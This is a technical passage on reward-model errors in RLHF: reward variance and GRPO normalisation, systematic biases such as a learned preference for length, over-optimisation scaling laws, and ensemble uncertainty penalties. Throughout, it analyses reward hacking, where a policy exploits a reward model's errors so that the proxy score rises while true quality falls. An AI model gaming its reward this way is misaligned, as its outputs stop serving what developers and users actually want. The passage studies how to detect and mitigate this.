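The division also has a benefit, because training is slow when the scores barely differ. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider the variance of the scores among responses the current policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

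They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A large reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the training data for five smaller ones. Razin and colleagues also compressed the true reward so that it gave more similar scores but kept the same ranking. They put all the scores on a common scale first, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without separating the responses any better. Four of the seven rewards are shown here:

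| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one learned reward model worked better than the true reward.

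After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations appear to come from only six rewards, the five learned ones and the compressed one, which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The learned rewards also lost their advantage with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

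High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but the true reward rose less because the model was inaccurate. Best-of-n selection, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would largely undo the compression in this experiment, which would be useful because those small differences were real. In the example with four equally good responses, the same division would enlarge only error. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, and so needs an independent estimate of the reward model's error before deciding whether to divide.

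### Random and systematic errors over many updates

One reply to these concerns is that random errors in individual updates hardly matter, because they push the policy in different directions and should mostly average out over the many small updates in training.

This is largely right for errors that are unrelated to anything the policy can learn, though they still slow training. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that with GRPO's division, the minimum error in a prompt's estimated gradient grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance, so prompts with clustered scores give the noisiest updates. But noisy updates are a much smaller problem than updates that consistently point the wrong way.

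Developers often keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy, as in the experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A fixed reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same response. If it overrates long answers, it does so in every batch, and the policy can learn to write longer answers to every prompt.

Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have two equally good responses, that the longer one gets an undeserved bonus of 0.01, and that each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.015. The longer response then scores higher about 68% of the time. With GRPO's division, the higher-scoring response always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, so the longer response has an average advantage of about 0.36. Over the 1,000 prompts, the longer responses' advantages total about 360. With random errors alone, the total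 would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 32.

On a clear prompt, where one response is truly better by 1, the better response gets an advantage of 1 with the division. The bias on the 1,000 close prompts therefore pushes towards length as strongly as about 360 clear prompts push towards quality. Without the division, the bonus contributes only 0.005 per close prompt, or 5 in total, and each clear prompt contributes 0.5, so the bias is only as strong as ten clear prompts.

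Normalisation can also turn random variation into a systematic error. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that predict the probability of uncertain outcomes. When GRPO divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the expected advantages favoured overconfident predictions, and more samples wouldn't correct this. Removing the division made the advantages approximately unbiased.

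Averaging helps even less in best-of-n selection. Only the highest-scoring response to each prompt is selected, and that response is more likely to be one whose reward error is positive. The losses therefore add up across prompts instead of cancelling.

### Over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when optimisation continues for a long time. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward, called it the gold reward, and used it to label pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised against them. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This decline in the gold reward is called over-optimisation.

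With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold reward by

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

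The labels in the 2022 experiment always favoured the response with the higher gold reward, so noisy labels can't explain the decline. Independent normal errors can't explain it either because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the gold reward would then rise with the score. The smaller reward models must have had heavier-tailed errors or errors that depended on the response. This is good evidence that averaging doesn't remove all the important errors, although the experiment measured errors against another reward model rather than human judgment.

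A recent follow-up asks how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a gain roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where K is the allowed divergence from the initial policy. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. When M is the limit, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

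They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n selection from up to 8,192 responses. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more clearly than they support the exact square root.

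In another version, random label noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The trend was the same, though the fit was slightly looser, and Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noise averages out with more samples. This supports the reply about random errors at the stage where the reward model learns from labels. It doesn't apply to a consistent preference for length or style, which more labels of the same kind would reinforce.

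### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Some methods try to detect unreliable scores and lower them. One approach uses an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. A developer can use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. If three models give one response 2.0, 1.1 and 0.2 and all give another 1.0, the first has the higher average, 1.1. But its lowest score is 0.2, and subtracting the variance from its average leaves 0.56. The second response scores 1.0 under both rules, so it ranks higher.

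*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that such rules were highly effective against over-optimisation in its experiments. Gui and colleagues cite a less optimistic paper from the same year by Eisenstein and colleagues, subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

An ensemble can average out or detect only errors on which its members differ. In the best-of-n example with t = 0.1 and s = 1, suppose all members share half of the error variance. Averaging five members raises the true gain from 0.018 to 0.023, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.025, out of a possible 0.18. If every member gives long answers the same undeserved bonus, their scores agree, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't offset the bonus. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*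 (2024) therefore trains the members to be more diverse, using small add-on modules instead of full copies of the network.

Another obstacle is that a full ensemble multiplies the memory and computation needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this overhead by giving one network several scoring heads and taking the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble.

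Conservative scoring with an ensemble of reward models can also reject good responses. The models may disagree about an unusual answer even when it is better than the others, and according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), taking the lowest score can reduce performance. When responses are nearly equal in value, even a modest penalty for disagreement can outweigh the true differences, so the policy may learn to write whatever the models agree on.

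*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead examines the sign of each advantage, which determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. It calculates how far the reward model's weights would have to move before the sign changed. For a linear scoring head and advantages without the division, this distance is

size of the advantage / distance between the response's representation and the group average.

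As with the linear reward model's margins, a small advantage is therefore more trustworthy when the response closely resembles the others in its group.
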